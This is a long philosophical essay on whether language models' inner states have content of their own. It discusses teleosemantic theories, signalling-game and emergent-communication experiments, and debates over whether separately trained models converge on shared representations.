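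The theory also offers an explanation of success and failure. If the heart stops, the organism dies, so pumping is good for the organism itself and not only by somebody else's standard. A language model seems to have nothing comparable. According to *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024), ChatGPT does not have to act to keep existing, and the loss function that shaped it is wholly external to its operations. Cojocariu similarly treats grounding as an achievement of organisms, which encounter the world as something that matters to them.

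*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) goes further and denies that any purely computational process could have norms of its own, on the grounds that a living cell continually regenerates its own machinery, whereas observers decide which physical events count as a computation. The point about observers is less damaging to teleosemantics than it appears, because training a network changes electrical charges in real memory chips. Observers may choose to read those charges as numbers, but they don't decide which charges lasted or which effects explain why they did.

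Making self-maintenance the only source of success also creates a problem. Males of some spider species mate even though the female then eats them. A male needs inner states that represent where the female is, and these can be wrong, but accurate ones shorten his life. Shea's theory avoids this because it does not rely on survival alone. Organisational theorists can extend the self-maintaining system to include offspring, but then an individual's own survival no longer determines what counts as success for it.

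The point about survival is more convincing as an argument about agency, the main subject of *Transforming Agency*. If nothing is good or bad for ChatGPT, we have reason to doubt that it acts on its own behalf, but that doesn't show that its states can't be wrong. Nothing is at stake for the weight in the bee-dance network when it gives the wrong distance, yet its history may still provide a standard by which the distance is wrong.

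The organisational theory does not obviously exclude every machine either. *OpenLife* (2026), a paper on artificial life with language-model agents, calls an agent autonomous in a life-like way if its own activity helps it continue to exist. The tradition behind this idea defines life by how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. Suppose that an agent pays for its server by doing translations and loses the server if it runs out of money. Misjudging what a customer wants could then end its existence. A strict defender of the theory would point out that the agent rents its hardware, whereas a cell produces its own membrane. That difference is real, but it is harder to see why it should affect whether the agent can be wrong about a customer.

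### Thermostats and simple controllers

If training can give a network's states content, the same reasoning may apply to far simpler machines. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on an article by Coelho Mollo and Millière, raises the example of a PID controller, a device that keeps something such as an oven at a target value. It sets the heating power from the present error, the error that has accumulated and the rate at which the error is changing:

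- power = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of the error

Suppose the oven is at 180 degrees and the target is 200, so the error is 20. The accumulated error is 300, and the error is shrinking by 1 degree per second. If P is 2, I is 0.1 and D is 5, the controller sets the power to 40 + 30 − 5 = 65 per cent. An engineer chooses P, I and D by trying different values and keeping those that hold the temperature steady. Kryszak asks why this tuning should differ in principle from fine-tuning a language model, since in both cases people judge success and the inner states survive because they guide successful behaviour.

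The usual response is to set a higher standard for representation. Shea requires a system to achieve its outcome across a range of conditions, and asks whether talk of representation adds anything to a description of the mechanism. Pulling a rifle's trigger moves the firing pin, which sets off the cartridge. Calling the pin's movement a representation of the trigger would add nothing to that explanation. The case for a thermostat made from a metal strip, which bends as it warms and opens a switch, is not much stronger. The oven controller has a better case, because it reaches 200 degrees whether the food is frozen or somebody has just opened the door. Shea accepts that the difference is a matter of degree, and describes a toy robot, about as simple as the oven controller, whose registers represent how far it is from a charging point.

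So his theory does admit some simple controllers. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and Searle answered that any theory of mind with that implication must be false. But a theory of content need not be a theory of belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a system can have states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

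The ownership question also arises for the oven. If its inner states represent the temperature only because an engineer wanted a steady oven, their content is derived from the engineer's purpose. A controller that adjusted its own P, I and D settings and kept the values that worked would have some claim to underived content. Attributing such content to an oven is odd, but no odder than attributing it to a bacterium with a magnet. Proving that a language model has underived content would therefore show much less than many people might expect.

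### What an output needs in order to mean something

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that language models' outputs are meaningless concerns sentences, not inner states, so it does not settle whether the content belongs to the machine. In their main example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally suppose that she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determined what she said, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

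They find the same dependence in words that are not ambiguous. If Sita calls a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall "quite tall", she is right only because she means tall for his age. They then argue more generally that any string of sounds could belong to many possible languages, and that only a speaker's intention determines which language's conventions apply. Someone who says there is something in the boot may be talking about a car, in British English, or footwear, in Canadian English. If a model had no intentions, none of this would be settled, and its sentences would only seem to have meaning.

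Even if this argument succeeds, W could still represent Poland's capital. A frog's signal has content though the frog intends nothing by it, and the same may be true of a state inside a model. One reason given for denying that language models have intentions is that they have learned only from text and so have no information about the things words refer to. That reason fails if the teleosemantic account of their inner states is right. But intending to tell someone about a bat also seems to require some grasp of how the listener will understand the words, and a theory of content alone doesn't show that a model has this.

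*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues instead that a model's outputs borrow their meaning from its designers' intentions. On this view, the model's sentences can be true or false, and its names refer derivatively. This could explain how "Warsaw" names a city when ChatGPT produces it. It helps less with Sita's sentence, because the designers had no intention about that particular window and cannot have decided which kind of bat was stuck in it.

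### Which part of an AI system has the content

If the content belongs to the machine, it can still be unclear which part of the machine has it. Many AI systems now combine one or more language models with stored memories, search tools and programs they can run. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the base model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system or a loop of tool use that extends over time. They suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories.

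Suppose a user tells an assistant that her sister Ana is allergic to nuts, and the assistant saves a note in a file. In a new conversation, it reads the note and orders a cake without nuts. The base model's weights are the same before and after, so they contain no information about Ana, though they may contain states about allergies that every copy of the model shares. During the first conversation, a pattern of activation in the running instance carries information about her, but this pattern vanishes when the conversation ends. Only the file connects the two conversations. If the assistant has anything like Millikan's unicept of Ana, that unicept belongs to the larger system that includes the file.

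The note has a producer in the first conversation and a consumer in the second. Whether its function is borrowed depends on how the two came to work together. If developers trained the model on tasks that lasted several conversations and rewarded it when its notes led to good results later, training shaped both how it writes notes and how it reads them. On Millikan's theory, even the first note about Ana could then have a derived function, as a new bee dance does. If developers just attached the file to a finished model and told it to keep notes, the arrangement depends on their intentions, as it does when someone attaches a robot arm to a model trained only on text.

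The forum post *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* suggests another way to identify the content's owner. On its account, an autonomous system has to keep its states connected to the same things, and mechanisms that correct for disturbances can do this without anyone's explicit intention. What these mechanisms keep a state connected to then determines what counts as a fault. An assistant might maintain the connection by checking an old note against the user's calendar, or by asking the user which Ana she means. No single conversation could maintain it, because each has access to only part of the record. If the user knows two people called Ana and the assistant files everything under one name, the notes from each conversation may correctly record what the user said, and the error of confusing the two people belongs to the system with the memory.

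## Experiments with agents that form their own categories and still communicate

Two parties can apparently communicate successfully for a while even when they categorize the world differently. For example, an assistant that treats two people called Ana as one person may talk to the user about them for weeks before the confusion causes trouble. Researchers have tested how well communication can work despite such differences, using artificial agents that start without a shared vocabulary and, in some experiments, without any categories.

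### A game with two lanterns

The simplest model is a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender, who cannot act, observes the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both get a reward if the act suits the state. According to *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021), Lewis assumed highly rational players for whom some signals stand out as natural choices. Brian Skyrms later showed that very simple learners can come to communicate without that rationality or any naturally obvious signals.

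The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates this with a sexton who watches for an invasion and colonists who see only the lanterns he hangs. Suppose that half of all attacks come by land and half by sea, and that both sides receive the same payoff:

| | Colonists prepare for land | Colonists prepare for sea |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by land | 1 | 0 |
| Attack by sea | 0 | 1 |

The sexton has one urn for each kind of attack, and each urn starts with a "one lantern" ball and a "two lanterns" ball. The colonists have one urn for each signal, and each urn starts with a "land" ball and a "sea" ball. Each side chooses by drawing a ball at random from the matching urn and putting it back. After a success, each side adds another ball of the kind it drew to that urn.

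1. The attack comes by land. The sexton draws "two lanterns", and the colonists draw "land" from their two-lantern urn. Both receive 1 and add a ball.
2. The attack comes by sea. The sexton draws "two lanterns" again and the colonists draw "land". Both receive 0, and the urns stay as they were.
3. The attack comes by sea. The sexton draws "one lantern" and the colonists draw "sea" from their one-lantern urn. Both receive 1 and add a ball.

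If the next attack comes by land, the sexton will hang two lanterns with probability 2/3, and the colonists will then prepare for land with probability 2/3. If he hangs one lantern instead, they will prepare for land with probability 1/3. Their chance of success is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, up from 1/2 at the start and the same for an attack by sea. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, proved that players who learn this way approach perfect coordination in the long run. Luck in the early rounds decides which signal goes with which attack.

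Players are less likely to reach perfect signalling in larger games. Barrett (2006) showed that with more than two states, they can get stuck using one signal for several states. With three states, for example, the sender might use one signal for two states and the other two signals interchangeably for the third, so the pair succeeds only two-thirds of the time. In Barrett's simulations, about 10 per cent of runs with three states failed to reach perfect signalling, as did 22 per cent with four states and 59 per cent with eight.

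After the three rounds above, two lanterns raise the probability of a land attack from 1/2 to 2/3. A sea attack is still possible, so if a signal's content were just the information it carries, two lanterns would not be false when the enemy came by sea. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, shows that Skyrms's information-based account of content has trouble with misrepresentation for this sort of reason. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, instead propose a "functional content", which depends on the states that help to explain why sender and receiver keep using the signal. Two lanterns have led to a payoff only when the attack came by land, so on this account they mean a land attack, and the sexton's signal in the second round was false.

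This content does not depend on how the sexton recognises an attack. One sexton might look for boats, while another listens for marching on the road and treats silence as a sign of boats. The colonists need not know which method he uses. But the game already divides attacks into land and sea, because both players start with an urn or a ball for each, so it cannot show how agents might communicate if they had to draw such divisions themselves.

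### Success with opposite codes

Two agents can coordinate perfectly while using their signals in different ways. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) had simple learning agents take turns as sender and receiver. The sender saw a red or green state, and the receiver opened or closed a switch. Both agents received a reward of 1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one, but the sender never saw what the receiver did, and neither agent knew in advance which action suited which colour.

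Suppose red requires opening the switch and green requires closing it. Agent A sends "ba" for red, and B opens the switch when it receives "ba". But B sends "ba" for green, and A closes the switch when it receives "ba". They succeed every time, although each would choose the wrong action if it received its own signal. Across 1,000 runs, pairs reached the maximum reward, but in about 40 per cent of runs the two agents almost always used the signals in opposite ways.

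When a third agent joined the pairs, the average reward was still only 0.80 after 10,000 more rounds. Trios whose members had all played with one another from the start almost always ended up with a single code. The third agent receives "ba" from both A and B, and can respond correctly to both only if they use "ba" for the same colour.

"Misunderstanding" is a slightly misleading word for what the pairs do. On Millikan's theory, "ba" means red when A sends it and green when B does, because those are the conditions under which each receiver's response has succeeded. Both signals are therefore true, and the pair has two one-way codes that use the same sounds.

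### The Talking Heads

Between 1999 and 2001, the computer scientist Luc Steels ran a large public experiment, described in *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels 2015), in which software agents had to form their own categories for what they saw. The agents travelled over the internet between robot bodies in Antwerp, Brussels, Paris, Tokyo, London, Cambridge and elsewhere. Two agents at the same site looked through cameras at the same scene, such as coloured shapes on a whiteboard. One chose an object and produced a word for it, and the other had to work out which object the first had chosen.

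The agents developed a common vocabulary that nobody had programmed into them. People could also teach them words, on site or through a website, so the vocabulary was not entirely the agents' own. The experiment was therefore a good demonstration but a poor test of what agents can achieve without human help.

Agents can also share a word while using different categories. Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, describe how one word can stand for both "bright" and "yellow" in a population for a long time if the brightest object in most scenes is also the only yellow one. The two meanings pick out different objects only when the agents meet something like a bright blue object.

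### The colour study

Steels and Belpaeme's own experiment, a computer simulation, measured the agents' categories directly. It used populations of ten agents with identical colour vision, based on a standard model of human vision that turns each colour into three numbers. The agents started without categories. Each category they formed consisted of one or more units, and each unit responded most strongly to one colour:

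- response = exp(−½ × (distance from the unit's preferred colour ÷ 10)²)

A unit therefore responds with a strength of 1 to its preferred colour, about 0.61 to a colour 10 steps away and 0.14 to one 20 steps away. A category's response is the weighted sum of its units' responses, and an agent assigns each colour to the category with the strongest response.

In the discrimination game, an agent on its own sees four colour chips from a set of 1,269, one of which is the target. It succeeds if it puts the target in a category that contains none of the other three. If it fails, it creates a new category centred on the target. Once its success rate is at least 95 per cent, it instead responds to failure by adding a unit to an existing category. Success strengthens the category, and unused categories fade. Within 1,000 games the agents succeeded almost every time, but they had divided up the colours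 differently from one another.

The guessing game adds language:

1. Two agents see the same four chips, and only the speaker knows the target.
2. The speaker finds a category that picks out the target and produces the word it links most strongly to that category, inventing one if necessary.
3. The hearer looks up the category it links to that word and points to the chip that fits best.
4. If the hearer is wrong, the speaker points to the target and the hearer adjusts its categories and its words.

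After a successful game, both agents strengthen the link between word and category by 0.1 and weaken competing links. They also strengthen the category itself, so an agent tends to keep the categories that help it communicate. After 10,000 games, the agents understood one another about 90 per cent of the time.

To compare categories, Steels and Belpaeme calculated the distance between two agents' sets of categories by matching each category with the nearest one in the other set. They then averaged this distance over all pairs of agents. Identical sets score zero. They repeated each experiment with five separate populations:

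| | Difference within a population | Difference between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination games only | 9.22 to 9.83 | 10.14 to 11.25 |
| Guessing games as well | 0.30 to 0.55 | 3.83 to 6.08 |

The score falls when agents have more categories, so it has no absolute meaning. It roughly halved even between populations that never communicated with each other, which suggests that agreement through language does not explain the whole drop. Comparing figures in the same row is safer. Without language, agents differed from others in their own population nearly as much as from agents in other populations, while with language they differed about a twelfth as much on average.

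Each agent kept its own categories, as people do with unicepts, and had no access to any other agent's. The agents still developed a common vocabulary. However, the experiment does not show that agents with very different categories can keep communicating, because communicating made their categories similar. The small differences that remained caused problems mainly with colours near a boundary, which two agents might name differently.

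The differences between populations are more striking, because the populations had the same vision, chips and task. Several ways of dividing up the colours worked equally well, and each population settled on one. Steels and Belpaeme also tried colours from photographs of natural and urban scenes, to see whether the real world favours certain categories. With a standard clustering method, agents given these colours differed from each other roughly half as much as agents given random colours.

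Agents' categories could also converge without language. In another version, the agents did not learn or communicate. Those that discriminated best left mutated copies of themselves, and after 50 generations the agents in each population had nearly the same categories. Like the kimu, they had inherited these categories from the same successful ancestors.

Jameson objected in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations* that the simulation leaves out much of the variation in how people see colour. Harnad (2005) argued in *Language and the game of life* that colours are unrepresentative of categories in general and that language is more than naming. In his view, language evolved because it lets people acquire new categories by instruction, without the trial and error that other species need. Both objections limit what the simulation can show about people,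 but Steels and Belpaeme were mainly trying to design robots and took no position on how people acquire colour categories.

These experiments are also limited because the designers chose the task, the reward and the rule that strengthens a category after successful communication. Given that rule, the finding that language made the categories more alike is not very surprising. But the designers did not choose the categories, so under a theory that bases content on an agent's history of success, each agent can still have categories of its own.

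### Neural agents with different eyes

In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of neural-network agents that exchanged only symbols and feedback about images. They measured how likely two agents were to use the same symbol for the same scene, and found that languages with more agreement were easier to learn. This measure of agreement compares the agents' symbols, not their inner representations.

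Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, measured both. Each of their two agents had a pre-trained image system that stayed fixed, and learned from scratch to describe photographs in sequences of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The agents received no common reward. The speaker proposed a sequence for a photograph, and the listener compared it with a sequence of its own:

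- probability of accepting = the smaller of 1 and (how well the speaker's sequence fits the listener's view of the image ÷ how well the listener's own sequence fits it)

If the speaker's sequence fitted half as well, the listener accepted it half the time. It then learned from whichever sequence it had kept.

Ochiai and colleagues compared the agents' inner representations by calculating how far apart each agent placed every pair of images, then correlating the two sets of distances. A correlation of 1 means that both agents rank the pairs in the same order of similarity, and a correlation near 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The team compared the agents' token sequences in the same way.

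| Image systems | Similarity of inner image representations | Similarity of token sequences | Correct image chosen from ten, using the other agent's sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 0.94 | 75.5% |
| Same family, different sizes | 0.42 | 0.87 | 62.0% |
| Different training methods | 0.07 | 0.67 | 35.5% |

The agents in the last row arranged images internally in almost entirely different ways, but they still did much better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. However, they shared far fewer sequences, each covering a broader mixture of images, and these sequences reflected one agent's arrangement of the images more than the other's. A common vocabulary may be limited to distinctions that both agents can draw, although three pairings and one collection of photographs are too few to establish this.

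High agreement is also uninformative when agents describe almost everything in the same way. In one variation, where the listener accepted every proposal, the similarity of the token sequences was still 0.77, but the agents used only three or four different sequences on average, compared with about 90 under the normal rule.

Ochiai and colleagues could not test whether communicating would make the agents' inner representations more alike, because the image systems stayed fixed. *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (Zhang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used agents whose inner representations could change. The agents learned to group emotions from facial expressions, voices and simulated bodily signals. Communication raised their agreement about which sign to use from 0.01 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.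 The similarity of their inner representations went from 0.18 to 0.22, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers reversed one agent's bodily response to happiness, so that happy events were modelled as unpleasant for it, agreement was still 0.49.

Zhang and colleagues compared the spaces in which their agents grouped emotions and found them about as different after communication as before, although the groupings themselves had changed. This is compatible with the colour study, where communication made the agents' categories much more alike, because Steels and Belpaeme compared the boundaries that agents drew within a colour space they all had from the start.

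Neither kind of similarity score settles whether two agents represent the same things, because the scores compare how vehicles are arranged. Two agents could have differently arranged vehicles and still represent the same things, as Helen Keller and a sighted person could both think about clouds. A high score is not conclusive either. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) points out that two agents' inner representations can come to resemble each other while losing their relation to the images. *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (2026) suggests that two agents with different sensors can cooperate without similar representations if each can convert its own into what the task requires, such as an estimate of when something happened.

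To find out whether Ochiai and colleagues' agents mean the same thing by a sequence, a teleosemanticist would ask why each agent kept it. Each kept it because it fitted that agent's own view of certain images, and those images may have shared different features in each view. One agent might have kept the sequence for pictures of animals and the other might have kept the same sequence for pictures of grass. As with "bright" and "yellow", the difference would go unnoticed until they saw an animal without grass, such as a cow on a beach.

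## Whether separately trained systems converge on one set of categories

Two of the image systems in Ochiai and colleagues' experiment arranged photographs in almost unrelated ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such differences shrink as models become more capable, even between a model that learns from pictures and one that learns from text, because the models are all approaching a statistical model of the same reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and the hypothesis treats pictures and sentences as such shadows.

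If the hypothesis is true, and if the way a model arranges its inputs reveals its categories, then separately trained models should end up with the same ontology. Critics have challenged both assumptions.

### How researchers measure alignment

Huh and colleagues use "representation" in the engineers' sense, for a function f that turns each input into a list of numbers. A kernel is a table of the similarities between every two inputs:

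- K(a, b) = f(a) · f(b)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Two models' kernels can be compared because both describe similarities among the same inputs, and kernel alignment measures how closely they agree. Comparing the models' lists directly would be pointless, because the first number in one model doesn't correspond to the first number in another.

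Suppose a vision model receives photographs of a dog, a wolf, a cat and a car, a language model receives their captions, and each model turns each input into two numbers:

| Input | Vision model | Nearest neighbour | Language model | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | wolf | (0.8, 0.6) | cat |
| wolf | (0.96, 0.28) | dog | (1, 0) | dog |
| cat | (0.8, 0.6) | wolf | (0.6, 0.8) | dog |
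| car | (0, 1) | cat | (0, 1) | cat |

For the vision model, the dog's similarity to the cat is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, and its similarity to the wolf is 0.96. For the language model, the dog's similarity is 0.96 to the cat and 0.8 to the wolf. The vision model places the dog nearest to the wolf, which looks like it, while the language model places it nearest to the cat, which is also a pet.

Huh and colleagues' main measure takes each input's k nearest neighbours in both models and counts how many are the same:

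- score = the average, over all inputs, of (neighbours in common ÷ k)

With k = 1, the two models give the same nearest neighbour for the wolf and the car but not for the dog and the cat, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. That is not far above chance, because each input has only three possible neighbours and unrelated models would score 1/3 on average. In general, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for n inputs. With k = 3 in this example, any two models would score 1.

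### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs. Models that did well on more of the 19 classification tasks arranged the photographs more similarly to one another. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and k = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. The highest scores were about 0.16, where chance would give about 0.01 and the maximum is 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment.

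"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why separately trained models might converge: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are better at finding the best representation, and neural networks tend toward simple solutions.

They also give a mathematical argument about contrastive learning, in which a model learns to distinguish inputs that occurred close together from inputs paired at random. In an idealised world, such a model ends up with this kernel, apart from a constant:

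- K(a, b) = log [probability of a and b together ÷ (probability of a × probability of b)]

If dogs and leads each appear in one scene in ten, and appear together in one scene in twenty, they occur together five times as often as they would by chance. Their similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. If every scene had exactly one picture and one caption, and no two scenes shared a picture or a caption, these frequencies would be the same in pictures and in text. A model trained on pictures and one trained on text would then arrive at the same kernel.

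Real pictures and captions do not match one to one. One caption fits many pictures, and Huh and colleagues admit that no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that when two kinds of input carry different information, the shared information limits how closely the models' representations align. They also accept that special-purpose systems might not converge, and that researchers who want human-like AI may be causing some of the convergence.

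### Correcting for chance

Some measures of alignment rise with model size even when the models are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. The first is width, the length of the list of numbers that a model produces for each input. Measures that compare whole kernels give unrelated models a higher score if their lists are long compared with the number of inputs. The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with more layers are more likely to get a high score by chance.

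Their correction estimates how high a score could be by luck:

1. Find the best score over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, using the same shuffle for every layer, and find the best score again. Repeat this many times.
3. Set a threshold that no more than 5 per cent of these scores exceed.
4. Calculate (original score − threshold) ÷ (maximum score − threshold), and count anything below zero as zero.

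There are only 24 ways to match four captions with four pictures, so the example above is easy to check. Eight of the 24 give a score of at least 0.5, and four of those give 0.75. The threshold is therefore 0.75, and the corrected score for the two models is zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how strongly alignment correlated with the language model's ability. After the correction, this correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment, a common measure that compares whole kernels, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for a measure that rotates one arrangement to fit the other as closely as possible. For the neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. The representations of more capable models were more alike in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were.

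Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that agreed on every distance would also agree on every neighbour.

### How fine the agreement is

In a small collection, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the number of inputs from 1,024 to 15 million and found that the neighbour score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Both models may match a car with the only other car in a small collection, but in a large one the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the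 larger collections.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the score falls at least partly because finding the nearest ten of several million inputs is a much finer test than finding the nearest ten of a thousand. If the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, the score stays roughly stable. Koepke and colleagues found this too, but they conclude that the models agree only on coarse categories. The two groups disagree less about the facts than about whether coarse agreement counts as convergence.

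Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the captions left out too much. Longer captions improved the match, but it levelled off at between 100 and 250 words and remained well below the agreement between two vision models. Newer language models also did not continue the original trend when the researchers ranked them by reasoning and knowledge tests.

Researchers have not settled whether models converge on larger-scale structure. Shi and colleagues found that Gröger's correction can remove a trend, because the score expected by chance may grow faster than the actual score when researchers pick the best pair of layers. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and alignment from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, the corrected trend remained positive.

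*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looks for larger-scale agreement by linking all the inputs into a single network with the shortest possible total length. The networks of more capable models shared more links. But Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88 per cent of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the neighbour score. According to *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), a model's score depends partly on how sensitive the model is to the details of a particular caption, and correcting for this changes which models appear most aligned.

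### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

In the early twentieth century, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word "Umwelt" for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. A bee's Umwelt includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to propose a different explanation of alignment, in which systems develop similar representations where their senses, bodies, goals, surroundings and resources impose similar demands, and systematically different ones where these demands differ. Unusual representations need not be poor models of reality, because they may suit the system's own needs.

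Comparing species gives the clearest evidence that surroundings alone do not determine what an animal represents. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor while humans have three, and the Bogong moth has visual neurons that it uses to navigate by the stars. Species can differ in this way even when they live in the same surroundings.

People differ from one another too. Learning to read creates a specialised region in the visual part of the brain, and evidence suggests that extensive childhood experience with Pokémon does something similar. People's brains also arrange familiar faces differently from unfamiliar ones.

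Bosch and colleagues find systematic differences in artificial networks as well. Most conventionally trained vision networks recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely more on overall shape. Networks trained on different tasks develop different representations, and so do networks that differ only in their random starting weights. The last finding only weakly supports the hypothesis, because differences that come from random starting weights are hard to explain as adaptations to different demands.

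Bosch and colleagues attribute the alignment that Huh and colleagues found to how much the models had in common. People took the photographs, wrote the captions, named the categories and chose the training tasks. The models may therefore have converged on a human Umwelt rather than on reality. To find out, researchers would have to compare models whose training people shaped much less, such as models of smell or echolocation.

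Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal. Echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers provide very different information, but all can reveal a solid object in the way. Bosch and colleagues expect such cases to arise because systems have overlapping needs, not because every system is moving towards one best model of the world.

Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that bees and moths are not counterexamples, because the hypothesis concerns systems with rich information and many tasks. Bosch and colleagues doubt that extra brain capacity and data would give a bee human representations, but they allow that a huge model might contain many Umwelten at once. Nobody has yet built the systems that would settle this. In any case, if Millikan is right that the world contains far more real kinds than anyone tracks, two systems could represent the same world accurately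 while tracking different kinds.

### Why alignment leaves content open

Even perfect alignment would not show that two models represent the same things. Landau and Keren argue that Huh and colleagues begin with the engineers' sense of "representation" but draw a conclusion that requires the philosophers' sense. A kernel records only which inputs produce similar states, so it doesn't solve the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren think the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

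They add that Gröger and colleagues' results show that this problem matters in practice, because larger models have more opportunities for accidental alignment. But accidental alignment is a separate problem from undetermined content, because researchers who fully corrected a score for chance would still have to find out what the aligned states are about.

Suppose two companies use identical networks to sort photographs of apples. The first makes juice and wants sweet apples, so its training program corrects the network using readings from a sugar meter. The second packs gift boxes and wants apples of matching colours, so its program uses a colour chart. In the training photographs, the redder an apple is, the sweeter it is. The networks can therefore start alike, receive the same corrections and end up with the same weights, as the two teams' Othello models did. They then score perfectly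 on every measure of alignment.

Later, both companies buy a new variety that is sweet but stays green. The first network sends these apples to the crate for sour fruit, and the second sends them to the crate for green fruit. The same pattern of activation is false in the first network and true in the second, on Millikan's or Shea's theory. The first network succeeded in training because its state corresponded to sweetness, and the second because its state corresponded to colour. Neander's theory might give both states the content "green", since both networks respond to sweetness only by responding to colour. The kernels cannot show which theory is right.

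A kernel also doesn't determine where one category ends and another begins. In the vision model's arrangement of the four pictures, the dog is close to the wolf, the cat is a little further away and the car is furthest. These distances are the same whether the system that uses the model's states treats only the dog and the wolf alike, and so has a category of canines, or treats the cat like them too, and so has a category of animals.

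This agrees with mathematical work on simple networks. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proved that in networks with two layers of weights and no other processing, the same internal representations can support different functions. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that two networks from a more realistic class can also compute entirely different functions and still come equally close to the same reference arrangement.

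### Different arrangements of the same things

Two systems can also arrange their inputs differently and still represent the same things, as Helen Keller and her readers did. Suppose a third company also makes juice and trains its network with a sugar meter, but the network sorts apples by smell. It places a sweet green apple close to a sweet red one, while the camera network places it close to a sour green one. The two arrangements may have little in common, but in both networks the states that direct apples into the juice crate represent sweetness, although the smell network classifies the new variety correctly more often.

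Braun and colleagues also proved that networks can compute the same function with different inner representations. In a network with one weight in each layer, multiplying an input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same answer as multiplying it by 12 and then by 0.5, but the intermediate value is six times larger in the second case. Inner representations can vary far more in networks with many weights. They trained a network to place items in a hierarchy, and showed that its inner states could be arranged in the shape of an elephant without changing any of its answers.

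This freedom disappears if a network has to keep working when small random errors affect its weights, because its internal arrangement then has to reflect the task. Trained networks may therefore resemble one another partly because such arrangements are robust, which would explain some of the resemblance without assuming that the networks are all converging on one reality.

One finding seems to point the other way. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that networks with very similar representations almost always support a task about equally well, though networks with dissimilar representations often do too. The juice and gift-box networks fit this result, since either could supply the information the other's sorter needs. Baker and colleagues distinguish information in a usable format from information a system actually uses. Alignment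 is good evidence about what two systems could use their states for, but on a teleosemantic view, content depends on what the systems have used those states for.

### What would count as evidence of a common ontology

Landau and Keren think stronger claims about representation would require researchers to identify the vehicles inside each model, find out how these contribute to success and failure at a task, and trace their effects on later processing. The experiments that altered the Othello model's inner board are an example of this approach.

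To show that two models share a category, researchers would also need cases in which the properties the models might represent don't occur together, as with sweetness and colour in the new apples. The models share a category if the same conditions explain their past successes, so that their states would be correct in the same cases. They can still make different mistakes, as the camera network and the smell network do about sweetness, because sweetness is the standard for both.

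A common ontology would require agreement across many categories, in systems with different senses and tasks. Two models that both separate dogs from wolves may agree only because they were trained on captions written by people who make that distinction. Agreement would be more impressive if a model trained on smells and another trained on echoes, both without human labels, came to track the same kinds.

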